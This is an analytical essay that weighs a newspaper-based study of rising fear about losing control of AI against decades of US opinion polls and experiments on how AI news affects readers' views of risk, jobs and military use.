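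This is some evidence that the trend was not limited to one newspaper, but it can't confirm that the fear tripled. The tripling is measured against the 1980s, and Reddit did not exist until 2005. Even a perfect match from 2010 to 2015 would not show whether people feared losing control of AI more in 2010 than in 1987.

Reddit is also not independent of the press, since its users share and argue about news articles. If fifty people discuss a column about Musk's warnings, one journalist may have raised the count by fifty. The program also learned to recognize the fear from newspaper text, so it probably missed people who expressed it differently. If users joked about killer computers in 2010 but had picked up the vocabulary of newspaper columns by 2015, the measured share would rise without anyone becoming more afraid. Fast and Horvitz report no recall figure for the Reddit posts, so it is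 hard to know how many the program missed.

### What people tell pollsters about human survival

Fast and Horvitz cited two polls, from 2015 and 2016, as evidence of "increasing existential fear", although one-off polls can't show an increase.

In spring 2015 the Monmouth University Poll asked 1,005 American adults how worried they were that AI machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race", and 44% were very or somewhat worried. When it asked 805 adults the same question in January 2023, the figure was 55%, and the share who were very worried had grown from 16% to 25%. Given the margins of error, the true rise in the combined figure could be anywhere from about 4 to 18 points, but chance is unlikely to explain all of the increase.

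The rise in fear in Monmouth's polls fits the newspaper trend, but the two barely overlap in time. Monmouth first asked the question about a year before the New York Times data end, so its polls show that fear grew after that but can't show whether it had been growing since the 1980s.

The 2015 poll also gives a reason to doubt that news coverage and fear are closely connected. About a third of respondents had heard nothing about recent developments in AI, and 47% of them were worried, compared with 44% of those who had heard a lot. In 2023 the Monmouth University Poll again found similar levels of worry among people who followed AI news and people who didn't. Perhaps the worried people who hadn't followed the news got the idea from films, or formed an opinion on the spot after the interviewer described computers "being able to think for themselves".

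Education made a much larger difference. In 2015, 54% of people with a high-school education or less were worried, compared with 28% of college graduates. New York Times readers are unusually educated, so they were probably less worried than the public they were taken to represent.

The polling company YouGov has asked a blunter question several times since April 2023: how concerned are people that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth"? YouGov (2023) asked it again that November, and MarketingProfs reported on another repeat in late 2024. Concern fell by ten points between the first and last of these surveys, although the press was writing far more about AI than before ChatGPT. YouGov (2025) then found concern rising again.

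Two 2026 polls show how much responses depend on a question's wording. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll for the magazine The Argument that asked 3,008 registered voters about the likelihood of extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about concern instead.

| Date | Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
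| Spring 2015 | Monmouth University Poll | Worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race | 44% |
| January 2023 | Monmouth University Poll | The same | 55% |
| April 2023 | YouGov | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| November 2023 | YouGov | The same | 43% |
| Late 2024 | YouGov, reported by MarketingProfs | The same | 36% |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument, reported by Jain | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
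| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The jump from 36% to 73% in two years does not mean that fear doubled, because YouGov and Quinnipiac worded their questions differently. A system can threaten human survival without ending it, so more people can agree with Quinnipiac's wording. Monmouth's wording is closer to Quinnipiac's, and both pollsters interview people by telephone, so the 18-point difference between their latest figures is better evidence of a real increase, though it does not establish a trend. Quinnipiac also published its poll just after a round of warnings about rogue AI agents, so its figure may reflect a temporary peak in concern.

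The gap between 73% and 27% is easier to explain, because someone who thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance of extinction can sensibly be very concerned and still call it unlikely. Concern may also have little effect on what people want from politicians, since Jain reported that only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Almost all of those who considered extinction likely did not name it. The newspaper count includes passing mentions, so it also doesn't show how high a priority the issue is.

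Extinction is also narrower than loss of control as Fast and Horvitz defined it. Other polls from September 2026 cover topics closer to their definition. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. Eight in ten wanted the US government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, though someone can support that policy without expecting humans to lose control of AI.

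When a Quinnipiac University poll asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the same. The newspaper study had no label for the fear that more people now put first, except where it concerned the military.

### A question from 1987

One poll question reaches back to the start of the newspaper data. In 1987 the polling firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans whether AI would do more good than harm, more harm than good, or about equal amounts of each. Monmouth University Poll repeated the question in 2015, more than a year before the New York Times series ended, so a little of the long-run evidence that Fast and Horvitz lacked already existed. Monmouth asked it again in 2023, and *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports results from a similar question.

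| Year | Poll | More harm | More good | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Cambridge Reports | 39% | 20% | 29% |
| 2015 | Monmouth University Poll | 42% | 11% | 43% |
| 2023 | Monmouth University Poll | 41% | 9% | 46% |
| 2026 | Gallup | 39% | 9% | 52% |

In 1987, twice as many people told pollsters they expected net harm from AI as expected net good. The New York Times was publishing two or three optimistic AI articles for every pessimistic one, so its coverage was a very poor guide to how people felt about AI at the time. Part of the mismatch arose because the pollsters asked about AI's effect on society, while an article about a clever new program could be optimistic about the technology without considering that effect.

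The polls and the newspaper agree more closely about change over time. Between 1987 and 2015, the share of people expecting more harm than good rose by only three percentage points, and the newspaper's overall tone also held steady. The poll result doesn't rule out a growing fear of losing control, because the answer "more harm than good" doesn't give a reason. Someone who worried about unemployment in 1987 and about runaway machines in 2015 would have given the same answer both times. But if that fear did spread, it did little to increase the share of people who expected more harm than good.

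Hope declined more clearly, with the share of people expecting more good than harm falling by almost half between 1987 and 2015. The share expecting equal good and harm grew by 14 points. Some of that growth probably came from people who had been undecided, since about 12% gave none of the three answers in 1987, compared with 4% in 2015.

Opinion also swings over shorter periods, despite the stable figures. Gallup found 40% expecting more harm in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. With no figures between 1987 and 2015, similar swings could have gone unrecorded. Such gaps are normal. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that most surveys on AI offer only a snapshot.

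### Jobs, weapons and the newspaper's hopes

Fear for jobs was widespread by the time the New York Times was covering it much more. In 2015, 72% of Monmouth's respondents thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy, and in 2023 the figure was 73%. Nobody asked the question before 2015, so the newspaper's coverage may have changed before public opinion, after it or at the same time.

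Worry about jobs has grown recently. In a March 2026 survey also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Quinnipiac University Poll found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier. Gallup found that 79% expected fewer jobs over the next decade, up from 73%. People are much less worried about their own work. Only 30% of employed respondents in the Quinnipiac survey were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, though that was up from 21%.

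Opinion on military AI depends heavily on how it is used. The share of Monmouth's respondents who called it a bad idea for armed drones to choose which buildings to attack rose from 54% in 2015 to 63% in 2023. This fits the growth in concern about military AI that Fast described in his post. In March 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found 51% against the military using AI to select targets and 36% in favour, but an almost even split on using it for surveillance. Gallup found in 2025 that support for American AI weapons was conditional on other countries developing them first, a kind of condition that a count of articles about killer robots can't capture.

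On ethics, YouGov found in July 2026 that 73% of Americans did not trust AI to make ethical decisions and 11% did.

The newspaper's growing hopes have less support in current polls. A 2026 Quinnipiac University poll found people divided on healthcare, with 45% expecting AI to do more harm than good and 43% expecting more good than harm. In education, 64% expected more harm and 27% more good, compared with 54% and 32% a year earlier. Because opinion can change that quickly, the 2026 poll can't show that the public was equally doubtful in 2016. Still, the newspaper's growing hopes for AI in schools did not lead to lasting public confidence.

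### Whether coverage changes readers' minds

Public concern has risen sharply alongside press coverage at least once. Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was still 52% in June 2026. ChatGPT's arrival could explain the increases in both concern and coverage, since people could try it as well as read about it. Experiments can separate the effect of reading from the effects of other events that year.

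Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three such experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and published the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times. One group read five items about existential risks, a second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

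Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in their first experiment and 0.25 in their third. This is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

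They mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In the first experiment, the existential headlines slightly raised concern about immediate harms. In the second, people expected those harms to be less serious, but the drop was just short of statistical significance after correction, and the third experiment found no such drop. In all groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

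These results make it plausible that the growth in loss-of-control articles added to public fear, but they don't show by how much. The participants had to look at five alarming items in a row, whereas a newspaper reader might see one in a week and skip it, and the experiments did not test whether the effect lasted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, adds that a finding about individuals does not show whether such stories divert funding or regulators' attention.

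A Dutch study of ordinary news reading found less influence. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) asked whether the press had stirred up a panic about ChatGPT. They surveyed a panel of Dutch people repeatedly during 2023 and collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from 11 news outlets. They used software to rate each sentence about ChatGPT as positive, neutral or negative, then matched the ratings to what each person had been reading.

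People quickly learned that ChatGPT existed, but exposure to news about it did not ultimately change their views of its effect on society. Dubèl and colleagues also found no clear sign of panic in the articles, so readers may have encountered little alarm. Their result is compatible with the experiments, because months of mixed coverage of a chatbot may not change opinions even though a frightening headline can shift them a little. Neither study followed the same readers through years of growing coverage, which a direct test of the New York Times trend would require.

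### Fast's warning about experts and the public

In a HackerNoon post about the study, Fast called the gap between the public and AI experts "troubling". He wrote that experts had become more sceptical about radical progress in the near term while public fear of its dangers was growing. He warned that this gap could lead to poorly considered regulation of research. He was more willing to see worries about jobs and military uses shape policy.

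His evidence about experts was thin. He quoted Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, who said researchers would be "baffled" if they could soon build machines as intelligent as a mouse, and called this view representative. But machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 gave widely varying forecasts, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), though most expected "high-level machine intelligence" within a century. The median researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5%, as Hoes and Gilardi note.

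Fast may have been right that most experts doubted rapid progress, since "within a century" is not soon. But Monmouth had asked people whether AI could *eventually* threaten humanity, so a person could answer "somewhat worried" and still agree with the median researcher about both the odds and the timing. The conflict Fast described between "public perception and reality" was therefore smaller than he suggested, at least for people who were thinking of the distant future.

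By late 2026, experts no longer fitted his description. Forbes Australia (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told a November event in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, said there that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

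Other researchers disagree, but they do not return to the view of 2016. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) argue that how quickly people and organisations change will determine how quickly AI affects society. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They too call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly.

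The pressure for regulation has also changed since Fast's warning. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, noted that leaders of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Their support makes the demand hard to dismiss as a misunderstanding by people outside the field.

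Fast's judgement about weapons has held up better. YouGov described a public dispute in March 2026 between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon over whether the military could use Anthropic's tools for autonomous weapons. Americans thought, by 44% to 25%, that AI companies should be able to restrict military use of their tools. Fast was wrong to treat loss of control as much less immediate. The public's worry in 2015 was not evidence of foresight, though, because people who had heard nothing about AI research were as worried as those who had heard a lot.
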